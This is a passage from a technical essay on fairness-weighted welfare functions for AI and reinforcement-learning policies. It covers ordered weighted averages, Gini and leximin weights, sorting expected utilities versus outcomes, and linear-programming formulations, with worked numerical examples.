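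Leximin compares the worst-off stakeholders first, then the second-worst-off if they tie, and so on. Weng notes that it is a limit of ordered weighted averages as the weights grow further apart. If utilities are whole numbers from 1 to 10, weights proportional to (1000, 100, 10, 1) are enough to reproduce the leximin ranking. Before scaling, C scores 4,455, D 3,366, A 2,369, B 2,358 and E 1,210. The thousands digit is the worst-off stakeholder's utility, and the later digits break ties. With a million stakeholders, the last weight would be 10^-999,999 times the first, so a program has to compare the positions one at a time instead.

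### Efficient policies that no weights select

A is Lorenz-efficient, but it does not come first on any row of the table, and no other non-increasing weights would make it the sole winner. The running totals of C are (4, 8, 13, 18) and those of E are (1, 2, 12, 22), so their average is (2.5, 5, 12.5, 20). A's running totals are (2, 5, 11, 20), which are no higher at any position. By the identity, the average of C's and E's scores is therefore at least as high as A's score, so at least one of the two scores at least as high as A. A can at best tie for first with C and E, which happens only with weights of (5, 5, 3, 3)/16.

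Weighted sums with weights attached to people also leave some policies unreachable. Suppose the available utility vectors are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Whatever the two people's weights, one of the first two vectors scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never selects (4, 4). Weng gives this as a reason to prefer non-linear functions such as an OWA, which selects (4, 4) whenever the worse-off person's weight is above 0.6. Attaching weights to positions makes policies like (4, 4) reachable, but an OWA still cannot select some others because it is a weighted sum of the running totals.

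The gap closes if the system can randomise between policies and the analyst evaluates each person's expected utility. A coin toss between C and E gives expected utilities of (2.5, 7, 3, 7.5), which Lorenz-dominate A's, so A is no longer efficient. For recommender systems that randomise their rankings, Do and Usunier prove that any policy that is best under strictly decreasing weights is Lorenz-efficient, and that every Lorenz-efficient policy is best, or tied for best, under some non-increasing weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) similarly claims that the policies with the highest generalized Gini scores are also best under some fixed weighting of people. The vector (4, 4) is a counterexample when those three vectors are the only options, so this claim also depends on randomising. The next section considers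 whether expected utilities are the right thing to sort.

For a fixed list of policies, an OWA is therefore not a neutral way to pick from the Lorenz-efficient set, because it rules out some compromises, such as A, whatever the weights.

### Reading weights as a tolerated loss

The ratio between two weights determines how much utility a transfer can lose without lowering the score. With the Gini weights for four stakeholders, taking 7 units from the best-off and giving 1 to the worst-off leaves the score unchanged, provided that the order of the stakeholders stays the same. A transfer between these two raises the score if it delivers more than a seventh of what it takes. A transfer from the second-worst-off to the worst-off must deliver at least five-sevenths to avoid lowering the score.

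Lorenz dominance could not rank deliveries over the line that wastes half the electricity. With four districts, the Gini weights are proportional to 7, 5, 3 and 1, from the worst-off district to the best-off. If the line serves the worst-off district and utility is proportional to supply, these weights favour taking the electricity from the third-worst-off district, since 7/3 is more than 2, but not from the second-worst-off, since 7/5 is less than 2.

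In a large population, the Gini weights make a gain for the worst-off person count about twice as much as a gain for the median person, and ten times as much as a gain for someone better off than 90% of people. But the weights vary little within the worst-off tenth, where a gain for someone at the first percentile counts only 1.1 times as much as a gain for someone at the tenth. This makes them a poor fit for a system whose most serious harms fall on the worst-off 1%. Under the Bonferroni weights, a gain at the first percentile counts twice as much as a gain at the tenth.

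Ratios are also easier to debate than scores. A committee can discuss whether to take three hours of electricity from a comfortable district to give one hour to the district with the longest blackouts, but it has no basis for deciding whether a policy should score 3.5 or 4.25.

### Making the weights independent of the number of people

A list of weights for four stakeholders says nothing about five. A function W of population share avoids this. W(p) is the total weight of the worst-off fraction p of people, with W(0) = 0 and W(1) = 1, and position k gets the weight

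wk = W(k/n) − W((k − 1)/n)

If W is concave, the weights never increase from the worst-off stakeholder to the best-off. The scores satisfy the principle of population because identical copies of a stakeholder share the weight of the original. The Gini weights come from W(p) = 2p − p², and the mean of the worst-off fraction s comes from W(p) = p/s for p ≤ s and W(p) = 1 for p > s.

Weights that do not come from such a function can shift with the length of the list. Under the Bonferroni formula, the worse-off half gets 75% of the weight when there are two stakeholders, 79% when there are four and almost 85% when there are very many. Two analysts who divide the same country into districts of different sizes would give the worse-off half different shares of the weight.

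W can have an adjustable parameter m, as in W(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^m. The score is then the expected utility of the worst-off of m people picked at random, so m = 1 gives the average and m = 2 gives the Gini weights. C scores above E only when the worse-off half has more than 5/8 of the weight, which happens when m is above about 1.4. Since D, B and A never come first on their own, the choice among the five policies depends only on whether the worse-off half has more than 5/8 of the weight.

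W can also be made of straight line segments. Do and Usunier combine total utility with the utility of a chosen share of the worst-off users. If a regulator wants the worst-off tenth of people to carry half the weight, with equal weights within that tenth and within the rest, the score is 4/9 of the mean for the worst-off tenth plus 5/9 of the overall average. Each person in the worst-off tenth counts nine times as much as anyone else. The sharp boundary is a weakness, since a transfer just across it counts for much more than a larger transfer between two people just inside it, but a regulator can explain the rule in one sentence.

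### Repeating the Lorenz comparison

An analyst might try to derive the weights from Lorenz dominance itself. *Infinite Order Lorenz Dominance for Fair Multiagent Optimization* (Golden and Perny, 2010) applies the comparison repeatedly to individuals' costs, where lower is better. Each round sorts the list of costs from highest to lowest and computes the running totals, which become the list for the next round.

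If each stakeholder's cost is 10 minus their utility, A's costs are (8, 7, 4, 1) and C's are (6, 6, 5, 5).

| Round | Running totals for A | Running totals for C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 15, 19, 20 | 6, 12, 17, 22 | Neither is lower throughout |
| 2 | 20, 39, 54, 62 | 22, 39, 51, 57 | Neither is lower throughout |
| 3 | 62, 116, 155, 175 | 57, 108, 147, 169 | C is lower throughout |

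Later rounds never reverse an earlier ranking, and almost every pair is ranked after enough rounds. Golden and Perny show that the final ranking is an OWA with decreasing weights. The weight at position k is proportional to sin((n + 1 − k)·π/(2n + 1)). For four stakeholders, the weights are about (0.35, 0.31, 0.23, 0.12), which decrease less steeply than the Gini weights.

We don't have to choose these weights, but we do have to choose whether to compare costs or utilities. If we repeat the comparison on nonnegative utilities, adding up from the lowest each time, the running totals count the worst-off stakeholder's utility most often. It eventually outweighs everything else, so the limit is leximin. The choice changes how A and E rank, since E is ahead at every position in the fourth round with costs, while A is ahead in the second round with utilities.

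### Asking people

A person's choice between two policies limits the weights they could be using. If someone uses an OWA and prefers C to E, they must give more than 5/8 of the weight to the worse-off half. Each further answer adds a linear inequality on the weights. The analyst can stop asking when all the weights that satisfy the inequalities give the same best policy.

Whether people use an OWA can be tested. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal had a different effect on three groups' waiting times, travel times, cost of a medical visit or years of life. Participants chose the proposal that was the "best compromise". The main test used equal groups and scenarios in which the sum of the benefits and their product, called the Nash product, favoured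 different proposals.

In one scenario, three proposals lower the cost of a medical visit for the three groups by (51, 1, 1), (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51) dollars. The second proposal has the largest sum, and the third has the largest product.

Some participants saw only the numbers and others also saw charts, with 102 people in each condition. Without charts, 54% of responses matched the product and 17% the sum. A bar chart that showed the sum as area should have helped the sum, but with it 76% matched the product and 12% the sum. The product also did better than the minimum. By contrast, Moore and colleagues cite experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which people preferred a higher total to a higher minimum. Most people seem to reject both the sum and the minimum, the two extremes among non-increasing weights.

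The experiment also included the "Inequality Sum", a rule close to an OWA. It adds up the benefits, multiplies the total by 1 − α, and subtracts α times the average gap between pairs of groups. When each of three equal groups has a third of the voting power and each pair counts once, this is a weighted sum of the sorted benefits with weights proportional to (1 + α, 1 − α, 1 − 3α). Setting α = 0.25 gives (5, 3, 1), the Gini weights for three stakeholders. Above α = 1/3, the last weight is negative and a gain for the best-off group lowers the score, so those settings do not test generalized Gini functions.

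Participants preferred the product's choice to the Inequality Sum's at every value of α tested except two, where the rules always made the same choice. In the scenario above, the Gini weights favour the same proposal as the product, scoring it 51 against about 45 for the second proposal. Moore and colleagues call for tests in the cases where the two rules are most alike.

The benefits were measured in dollars, days, minutes and years, so someone who thinks the first 50 dollars matter more than the next 50 could choose the product's proposal even if they wanted to maximise average utility. The results are therefore weak evidence about how to weight properly measured utilities. They are better evidence that a regulator who uses the plain sum of a physical quantity should not expect the public to see the outcome as a fair compromise.

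### A person whom the choice does not affect

The main objection to rank-based weights is that the ranking of two policies can depend on the utility of someone who fares equally well under both. For example, with weights proportional to (3, 2, 1), the ranking of (4, 4, c) and (2, 7.5, c) depends on c, the third person's utility under both policies.

| Third person's utility | Score of (4, 4, c) | Score of (2, 7.5, c) |
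|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 12 | 11.5 |
| c = 10 | 30 | 31 |

These scores use the weights before they are scaled to sum to one. In both cases, the first person loses 2 units under the second policy and the second person gains 3.5. When the third person has 0, the other two are in the middle and top positions, with weights 2 and 1, and the loss outweighs the gain. When the third person has 10, the other two are in the bottom and middle positions, with weights 3 and 2, and the gain outweighs the loss. The ranking switches at c = 6.5. The Gini weights for three stakeholders, (5, 3, 1)/9, produce the same reversal.

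Only the extremes, equal weights and leximin, remove the problem. For the ranking never to depend on the third person, the ratio between the other two people's weights must be the same whether the third person is below them, above them or between them. This requires w1/w2 = w2/w3 = w1/w3, and positive weights satisfy it only if they are equal. Under leximin, the ranking also never depends on the third person, because that person's utility is the same under both policies and so cannot decide the comparison. The reversal can occur only between policies that Lorenz dominance leaves unranked, since adding the same unaffected person to both policies never overturns a ranking by Lorenz dominance.

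For AI policies, the objection is that the ranking can depend on whom the analyst lists as stakeholders. Suppose two ways of running a city's electricity grid differ only in their effects within the city. Adding the rest of the country to the list can reverse the ranking, even though people there fare the same under both. A large unaffected group can change the weights a lot, though one unaffected person among a million would change them very little.

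The reply is that inequality depends on how everyone's utilities compare, including the unaffected person's. With weights of (3, 2, 1), the score is twice the total minus the gap between the best-off and the worst-off. Moving from (4, 4, c) to (2, 7.5, c) widens that gap by 3.5 when c = 0, because the second person moves further ahead of the third. When c = 10, the gap widens by only 2, because the first person falls further behind the third while the second catches up. Someone who cares about this gap has a reason to rank the policies differently in the two cases.

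Theories of choice under risk disagree in a similar way. Standard expected utility theory requires that an outcome shared by two gambles not affect the choice between them. Rank-dependent theories drop this requirement and weight each outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes. Anyone who accepts rank-dependence for gambles has less reason to reject it for ranking policies. This defense of rank-dependence is most convincing when the stakeholders live together and compare their situations, and much weaker when the list of stakeholders reflects an administrative boundary.

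### Additive functions as the rival

An additive welfare function avoids the reversal by summing the same increasing, concave function φ of each person's utility. The unaffected person adds φ(c) to both totals, so it cancels out. Square roots favour (2, 7.5, c) over (4, 4, c) for every c. Logarithms, which rank policies as the Nash product does, favour (4, 4, c) whenever c is positive. At c = 0, both products are zero and can't distinguish the policies.

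Additive functions also respect Lorenz dominance, and they can rank first some policies that an OWA cannot. In the running example, summing square roots puts A first with 8.60, ahead of C with 8.47, E with 8.32, and both B and D. Conversely, Do and Usunier note that generalized Gini functions can generate every Lorenz-efficient policy when the system can randomise, whereas the usual family of additive functions, powers and logarithms, cannot do so even then.

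The drawback of an additive function is that it usually needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to everyone's utility changes no OWA ranking, but it changes the ranking by sums of square roots, putting E first with 15.58, ahead of A with 15.43 and C with 15.23. An analyst who is confident that the zero is meaningful, as with a probability of harm, can use an additive function and ignore unaffected people. If the scale has a common unit but an arbitrary zero, an OWA is safer, but the list of stakeholders needs as much scrutiny as the weights.

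### What the Nash product's axioms assume

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, compare the minimum, the generalized Gini function and the Nash product on four axioms for choosing a policy that affects several people:

- Pareto optimality, which requires a policy to score higher than any policy it Pareto-dominates.
- Anonymity, as defined earlier.
- Continuity, which requires that if one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as it.
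- "Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality", which requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each person's utilities under them.

They prove that only the Nash product, or an increasing function of it, satisfies all four axioms if the system has at least four actions in every state. The minimum violates the ratio axiom and Pareto optimality, since it gives (1, 1) and (1, 2) the same score. Generalized Gini functions with positive, strictly decreasing weights violate only the ratio axiom.

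Their counterexample has two people and two policies, with utilities of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375). Under the Gini weights for two people, (3, 1)/4, the scores are 0.5 and 0.47. If we multiply the second person's utilities by four, the vectors become (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5) and the scores become 0.875 and 0.94, so the order reverses. This violates the axiom, because the ratio between each person's utilities under the two policies is unchanged.

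The axiom has two implications. First, the ranking must not depend on anyone who has the same positive utility under both policies, because their ratio is 1 whatever that utility is. This is the objection about unaffected people. Second, multiplying one person's utilities by any positive number must not change the ranking, which amounts to saying that people's units of utility are not comparable.

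The second demand suits utilities from separate reward models, whose units are arbitrary. An analyst whose utilities share a scale can accept the first demand and reject the second. Most additive functions, including the sum of square roots, satisfy the first but not the second.

Mandal and Gan also prove that, with n people, the policy with the highest Nash product gives each person at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy with the highest minimum utility, if that minimum is above zero. They show that no larger fraction can be guaranteed in general. The guarantee therefore weakens as n grows, from half with two people to a millionth with a million.

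## Sorting expected utilities or sorting outcomes

So far, each stakeholder's utility has been a single number, but a policy usually has several possible outcomes. A model of an electricity grid might predict one pattern of blackouts if a storm arrives and another if it doesn't, with a probability for each. To give the policy one score, an analyst has to average over the outcomes and sort the stakeholders by utility, and the order of these two steps can change the score.

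The analyst can average each stakeholder's utility over the outcomes, then sort the averages and weight them. Economists call this the ex ante approach, because it compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The analyst can instead take the ex post approach, sorting and weighting the utilities within each outcome and then averaging the resulting scores. The last section used the ex ante approach to evaluate a coin toss between policies C and E.

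### A lottery between mirror images

Policy E gives the four stakeholders utilities of (1, 10, 1, 10). Suppose the system tosses a fair coin between E and its mirror image, (10, 1, 10, 1). The Gini weights, (7, 5, 3, 1)/16, give these scores:

| | Utilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 10, 1, 10 | 3.25 |
| Tails | 10, 1, 10, 1 | 3.25 |
| Average of heads and tails for each stakeholder | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 |
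| Policy C | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.25 |

The coin toss scores 5.5 and beats C if the analyst sorts the expected utilities, but it scores 3.25 and loses to C if the analyst sorts the utilities within each outcome. Every stakeholder has a higher expected utility under the coin toss than under C, but the toss always leaves two of them with a utility of 1.

The same conflict can arise with Lorenz dominance, so the choice of weights does not cause it. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, compared a policy that gives two people utilities of (3, 1) for certain to a lottery with an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4). The lottery's expected utilities are (2, 2), which Lorenz-dominate (3, 1). But (3, 1) Lorenz-dominates both of the lottery's possible outcomes.

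### Why sorting expected utilities never gives the lower score

When the weights never increase from the worst-off position to the best-off, an OWA is the lowest weighted sum that we can get by handing out the weights to people in any order. If a larger weight is on a higher utility and a smaller weight is on a lower one, swapping the two weights lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Repeating such swaps ends with the largest weight on the lowest utility. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards*, use this to show that the OWA is concave, since the minimum of several linear functions is always concave. The comparison then takes three steps:

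1. Give the largest weight to the stakeholder with the lowest expected utility, the next largest to the second-lowest, and so on. The weighted sum of expected utilities is the ex ante score.
2. Keep each person's weight the same in every outcome. The average of the weighted sums over the outcomes is still the ex ante score, because averaging and adding can be done in either order.
3. Within each outcome, the OWA is the lowest sum that any assignment of the weights gives, so it is no higher than the sum in step 2. The average of the OWAs, which is the ex post score, is therefore no higher than the ex ante score.

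If the weights are strictly decreasing, the two scores are equal exactly when one ranking of the stakeholders from worst-off to best-off is correct in every outcome.

Under the ex post approach, a lottery between policies gets the average of their scores, so it never scores higher than the best of them. A lottery can score higher than every policy in it under the ex ante approach, as the toss between E and its mirror image does.

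### Fair chances or fair results

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond made the best-known argument for considering people's chances. In his example, one policy gives person A a utility of 1 and person B a utility of 0, whichever way a coin lands. Another gives 1 to A on heads and 1 to B on tails. Total utility is 1 either way, but Diamond preferred the second policy because it gives B a "fair shake". According to *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018), Robert Strotz had published much the same example some years earlier. Under the Gini weights for two people, (3, 1)/4, the ex ante score is 0.25 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, while the ex post score is 0.25 for both.

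The argument for sorting outcomes is that people have to live with the result, whatever their odds were beforehand. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a climate change that will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse, but nobody's expected utility falls, because everyone has a chance of gaining. An ex ante analyst, who sorts expected utilities, would call the change harmless while knowing that the result will be bad.

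Fleurbaey instead defends the dominance principle that one policy is better than another if its outcome is better in every possible state. Suppose an adviser already knows how the coin will land and ranks outcomes as the analyst does. In the mirrored lottery, the adviser would recommend C whether the coin lands heads or tails. The analyst can work this out without the adviser, so it is hard to justify choosing the toss.

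A defender of fair chances can reply that the utilities are incomplete. If it is better for B to lose after a fair draw than to lose without one, B's utility should be higher after the draw. Fleurbaey attributes this view to the philosopher John Broome. It lets an analyst sort outcomes and still value lotteries, but someone has to decide how much having had a fair chance adds to the loser's utility. It probably adds very little for a household that loses power to its medical equipment.

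### Harsanyi's theorem and what each approach gives up

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result that makes the plain sum look hard to avoid. It has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some social utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

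It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant. In outline, the proof first shows that social utility can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities, because society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages both their lists and their social utilities. A function that always preserves averages is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the preference part of the third assumption lets us choose positive weights. If the utilities are on one scale, anonymity then makes the weights equal.

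An OWA with unequal weights must therefore break one of the assumptions.

| Rule | What it gives up | Ranking in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Any preference for equality | The toss and E tie, ahead of C |
| Sorting expected utilities | Expected utility for society, and even the dominance principle | The toss, then C, then E |
| Sorting outcomes | Pareto dominance between expected utilities | C, then the toss and E tie |

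Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, describe Harsanyi's result as the basis for most applied welfare analysis. They show that judging a price change by the median consumer's gain, which depends on a single position in the sorted list, violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition.

The theorem is less decisive than it looks because its utilities represent people's choices between gambles. Amartya Sen objected that such numbers reflect attitudes to risk and need not measure how well off anyone is, so their sum need not be a sum of welfare. Mongin and Pivato think Sen's point shows only that the numbers might not measure welfare, and that further assumptions could justify treating them as measures of it.

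The Pareto condition is also less compelling when people disagree about probabilities. In Mongin and Pivato's example, a project gives A 20 and B −10 in one state of the world, and A −10 and B 20 in the other. Each person thinks there is a 60% chance of the state that favours them, so both expect 8 and both support the project. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. A specification with a single world model avoids this problem because it uses the same probabilities for everyone, but stakeholders who distrust the model may not accept the results as their own expected utilities.

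Sorting outcomes still respects people's shared preferences when a risk creates no inequality. Suppose one policy gives everyone 4 for certain, and another is a gamble with an even chance that everyone gets 0 or everyone gets 9. The OWA is 4 for the certain option and averages 4.5 for the gamble, so the analyst and every stakeholder prefer the gamble. Adding up the square roots of utilities would favour the certain option, since each person contributes 2 with certainty but only 1.5 on average with the gamble. Fleurbaey objects to this extra caution. He proves that a ranking that respects dominance, and respects unanimous preferences when there is no risk or no inequality, must use the expected value of an "equally distributed equivalent", which is the utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. An OWA whose weights add up to one is such an equivalent.

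His criteria share a drawback with the OWAs in the last section, in that people whom a decision does not affect can change the ranking. Under risk, this happens even with additive functions. For example, the equally distributed equivalent of a sum of square roots is the square of the average square root, and the utilities of unaffected people can change which policy gives it the higher expected value.

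### How researchers in reinforcement learning choose

Work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error, is divided on whether to sort expected utilities or outcomes. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) address the question for the Nash product, and their argument applies to OWAs too. They compare an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with a policy that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The lottery has the higher product of expected utilities, but the product of the users' actual utilities is zero in every run. They therefore compute the product for each outcome and then average, so that a policy that is unfair in every run is not rated as fair.

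Siddique, Weng and Zimmer instead apply the generalized Gini function to the users' expected rewards, which lets a system become fairer by acting at random. One of their three algorithms, however, applies the function to individual predicted outcomes because the expectation is hard to compute. They acknowledge that this algorithm therefore maximises a lower bound on their objective.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the actions of an already trained system to make its results fairer. They choose the welfare of expected rewards over expected welfare because, they say, expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness when the welfare function is nonlinear. But nonlinearity explains only why the two scores differ, not which is better. Their method also rewards each action by how much it raises the OWA of the rewards accumulated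 so far. Over a run, these increases sum to the OWA of the final totals, minus a constant, so maximising their average maximises expected welfare, not the score they chose. They treat the two objectives as equivalent, but on the mirrored lottery expected welfare is 3.25 and the welfare of expected rewards is 5.5. Their experiments can still show fairer results, but not which objective a designer should use.

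### Harms that strike everyone together

Suppose a million people are affected, and each has a utility of 1 if unharmed and 0 if harmed. Each of the following policies harms 1,000 people in expectation. The scores use Gini weights.

| Policy | Sorting expected utilities | Sorting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone is harmed | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 people, chosen at random, are certain to be harmed | 0.999 | 0.998 |
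| 1,000 people, known in advance, are certain to be harmed | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Sorting expected utilities distinguishes known victims from random ones, but treats a small chance of universal disaster the same as a steady toll of random accidents. Sorting outcomes ranks the policy that risks disaster as the best, because it leaves everyone equal whatever happens. Neither approach penalises a harm for striking many people at once, as many people want a safety rule to do.

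If an analyst uses each person's probability of harm as that person's utility, as suggested in an earlier section, the utilities are already averages over outcomes. Sorting them therefore cannot distinguish the first two policies.

Fleurbaey thinks aversion to catastrophe is attractive mainly because a disaster for one generation can endanger the next. He would count future people as stakeholders, which makes the extra aversion unnecessary if the model includes the effects on them. The analyst could also apply a concave function to each outcome's score before averaging, but in this example a square root only makes the first two policies tie. Any such function would also lead the analyst to reject some shared gambles that every stakeholder wants to take. It is simpler to set a separate limit on the probability that more than a given number of people are harmed, like the limits engineers draw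 on societal risk curves.

### One-off decisions and repeated ones

The two approaches differ most when a decision happens only once. If the system tosses the coin between E and its mirror image once, whoever loses has no later chance to recover. If it instead tosses a fresh coin each day, and each stakeholder's utility is their average over all the days, the ex ante score stays at 5.5. The ex post score rises from 3.25 for one day to 4.375 for two, which is already higher than C's score, and to about 5.32 for a hundred.

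A system that sorts outcomes can do better by keeping track of who has lost. If it uses E one day and the mirror image the next, everyone averages 5.5 over the two days without relying on chance. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household. To be fair, it needs to know whose favourite it bought last week, so its best choice depends on the past as well as the present. By contrast, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that when the aim is to maximise the score of expected rewards, some policy that depends only on the current situation is optimal, provided it can choose actions at random.

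Averaging over days is reasonable for small, reversible losses such as short blackouts, but no later gain makes up for a death. A person can also lose in every one of many separate decisions, a problem covered in a later section.

### Why plans based on expected utilities can unravel

Suppose the system sorts expected utilities and plans to toss the coin, then carry out E on heads and its mirror image on tails. This plan scores 5.5. But once the coin has landed on heads, the expected utilities are (1, 10, 1, 10), which score 3.25, while C scores 4.25. If the system evaluates its options again, it switches to C, and it does the same on tails, so it always ends up with C even though the original plan scored higher. If it could toss the coin again, it would, and it would have the same reason to toss again after every result.

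Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. It is a problem for step-by-step planning, which works backwards to the start, finding the best choice at each point. This method assumes that the rest of the best plan will still be best when the system gets there, but that assumption fails here. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer give an example with three situations and no randomness. The best policy for total discounted reward starting from the first situation picks one action in the second, but the best policy starting from the second picks the other.

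They also prove that the problem need not arise when the system runs indefinitely and the objective is the long-run average reward, provided the system can always get from any recurring situation to any other. What happens early on then has no effect on the average, so one policy is best from every starting point.

Fleurbaey reports a reply by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who argue that decisions should depend on the past. Once the coin has given everyone a fair chance, the system has no reason to give them another. An ex ante specification therefore has to state the time from which expected utilities are calculated, and the verifier has to judge the whole policy from that time. A deployed system that follows a fixed policy will then keep to the plan. But if its operators retrain it after the coin has landed and recalculate expected utilities, they will have a reason to break the commitment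 that made the lottery fair.

Sorting outcomes does not create this inconsistency as long as the system tracks each stakeholder's total so far. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* gives an example with two stakeholders in which the system can add 1 to either total before the run ends. It should help the second stakeholder if the totals are (10, 2) and the first if they are (2, 10). Planning backwards works again if the description of the current situation includes the totals, but the system must then plan for every combination of totals it might reach.

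## Computing the policy that scores best

An analyst can score a short list of policies one at a time, but a system that chooses among five actions in each of 50 situations has about 10^35 deterministic policies, and more if it may act at random. If the analyst sorts expected utilities, a computer can search all these policies at once by linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software handles linear programs with millions of variables. Larger problems, and those without a model of what each action does, need learning methods, which usually cannot guarantee finding the best policy.

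### Writing a sorted score as a linear program

As the last section explained, an OWA with non-increasing weights is the lowest weighted sum that any assignment of the weights to people gives. A linear program could include one inequality for each assignment, but there are 24 assignments for four stakeholders and 3.6 million for ten. Do and Usunier describe the standard alternative, a much smaller program that Ogryczak and Śliwiński published in 2003. It uses a formula that gives each running total Lk without sorting:

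Lk = the highest value, over all t, of k·t − Σi max(t − ui, 0)

Here t is a trial utility level, and the sum is everyone's total shortfall below it. If t is the utility of the k-th worst-off stakeholder, subtracting the shortfalls from k·t gives the sum of the k lowest utilities, and no other t gives more. Raising t by a small amount adds k times that amount to the first term and subtracts that amount for each person at or below t, so the value rises while fewer than k people are at or below t and falls once more than k are. Under policy C, with utilities of (4, 4, 5, 5), the formula for k = 3 gives 12 at t = 4, 12 at t = 6, and a maximum of 13 at t = 5, which is the sum of the three lowest utilities.

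To make the formula linear, we replace each max(t − ui, 0) with a new variable bi that must be at least t − ui and at least zero. The solver is maximising, so it lowers each bi as far as these limits allow. A poor choice of t or bi can only understate Lk.

Perny and colleagues explain why a more obvious formula for Lk fails. Lk is the lowest weighted total of utilities we can get by sharing out k units of weight, with at most one unit per person. But a program that maximises the score would choose the weights that give the highest total instead. The formula with t is the dual of this minimisation, a maximisation with the same optimal value.

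The score is a sum of running totals, each multiplied by the drop in weight after its position, so the full program is:

- Maximise Σk (wk − w(k+1))·(k·tk − Σi bik), with w(n+1) = 0.
- For every stakeholder i and position k, bik ≥ tk − ui and bik ≥ 0.
- Some available policy gives the utilities u1, ..., un.

This program has n variables tk and n² variables bik, which is about a million variables for a thousand stakeholders and 10^12 for a million stakeholders. A position where the weight does not change has a multiplier of zero, so we can leave out its variables. If the weights drop at K positions, about K·n variables are enough. The last running total, Ln, is the plain sum of utilities and needs no extra variables. For a million people and a rule that combines the mean of the worst-off tenth with the overall average, the program needs one t and a million b's.

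Gini weights drop at every position in the sorted order, so the program needs all n² variables. An analyst can approximate the weights by dividing the stakeholders into ten equal groups by position and giving everyone in a group the group's average weight. This changes the score by at most 1/400 of the gap between the best-off and worst-off stakeholders, and the program then needs only about nine variables per stakeholder.

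### Adding the system's choices

It remains to describe which utilities the system can deliver. For a Markov decision process, Perny and colleagues use a standard linear program whose variables count how often the system takes each action. Its symbols are:

- s is a state, meaning a situation the system can be in, and a is an action.
- μs is the probability that the system starts in s.
- p(s′, a, s) is the probability that taking action a in state s′ leads to s.
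- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.
- ri(s, a) is stakeholder i's reward when the system takes a in s.
- x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the system takes a in s. Together these numbers form the occupancy measure.

Every x(s, a) must be at least zero, and every state s must satisfy a flow constraint:

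Σa x(s, a) − γ·Σs′ Σa x(s′, a)·p(s′, a, s) = μs

The flow constraints ensure that the system can be in s only if it started there or arrived from another state. Stakeholder i's expected utility is ui = Σs Σa ri(s, a)·x(s, a), which is linear in x. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s. Perny and colleagues' printed program for Lorenz vectors omits the flow constraints. Anyone who copies it needs to add them, because without them nothing limits how often the system can collect a reward.

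For a small case, suppose a battery serves two districts and starts charged. Serving district 1, which is nearby, gives that district a reward of 3 and leaves the battery charged. Serving district 2, which is remote, gives it a reward of 3 and empties the battery, which then takes one step to recharge. The discount factor is 0.5. Let x1 and x2 be the discounted number of times the system serves each district, and xE the number of times it recharges. The Gini weights for two stakeholders are 3/4 and 1/4, so the weight drops by 1/2 after the first position and by 1/4 after the second. The full program is:

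- Maximise (t − b1 − b2)/2 + (u1 + u2)/4.
- Charged state: x1 + x2 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·xE = 1.
- Empty state: xE − 0.5·x2 = 0.
- Utilities: u1 = 3·x1 and u2 = 3·x2.
- Shortfalls: b1 ≥ t − u1 and b2 ≥ t − u2.
- x1, x2, xE, b1 and b2 are all at least zero.

The solution is x1 = x2 = 0.8 and xE = 0.4, so whenever the battery is charged, the system tosses a fair coin to choose which district to serve. Each district's expected utility is 2.4, and the score is also 2.4. Always serving district 1 gives expected utilities of (6, 0), which score 1.5, and always serving district 2 gives (0, 4), which score 1.

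We can check that 2.4 is the maximum without repeating the search. The two flow constraints imply u1/6 + u2/4 = 1, so 0.4·u1 + 0.6·u2 = 2.4 for every policy. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are a mixture of the two ways to assign 3/4 and 1/4 to the districts, so no policy's Gini score can exceed 2.4. Solvers return such weights along with the solution, so a verifier can confirm that a policy is the best one under the model without trusting the solver.

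The same variables can also be used in constraints. Perny and colleagues maximise the total Ln while requiring each of the other running totals to reach a set level. If those levels are the running totals under the way operators run the grid today, the program finds the policy with the highest total that lowers none of the other running totals.

### Randomised and deterministic policies

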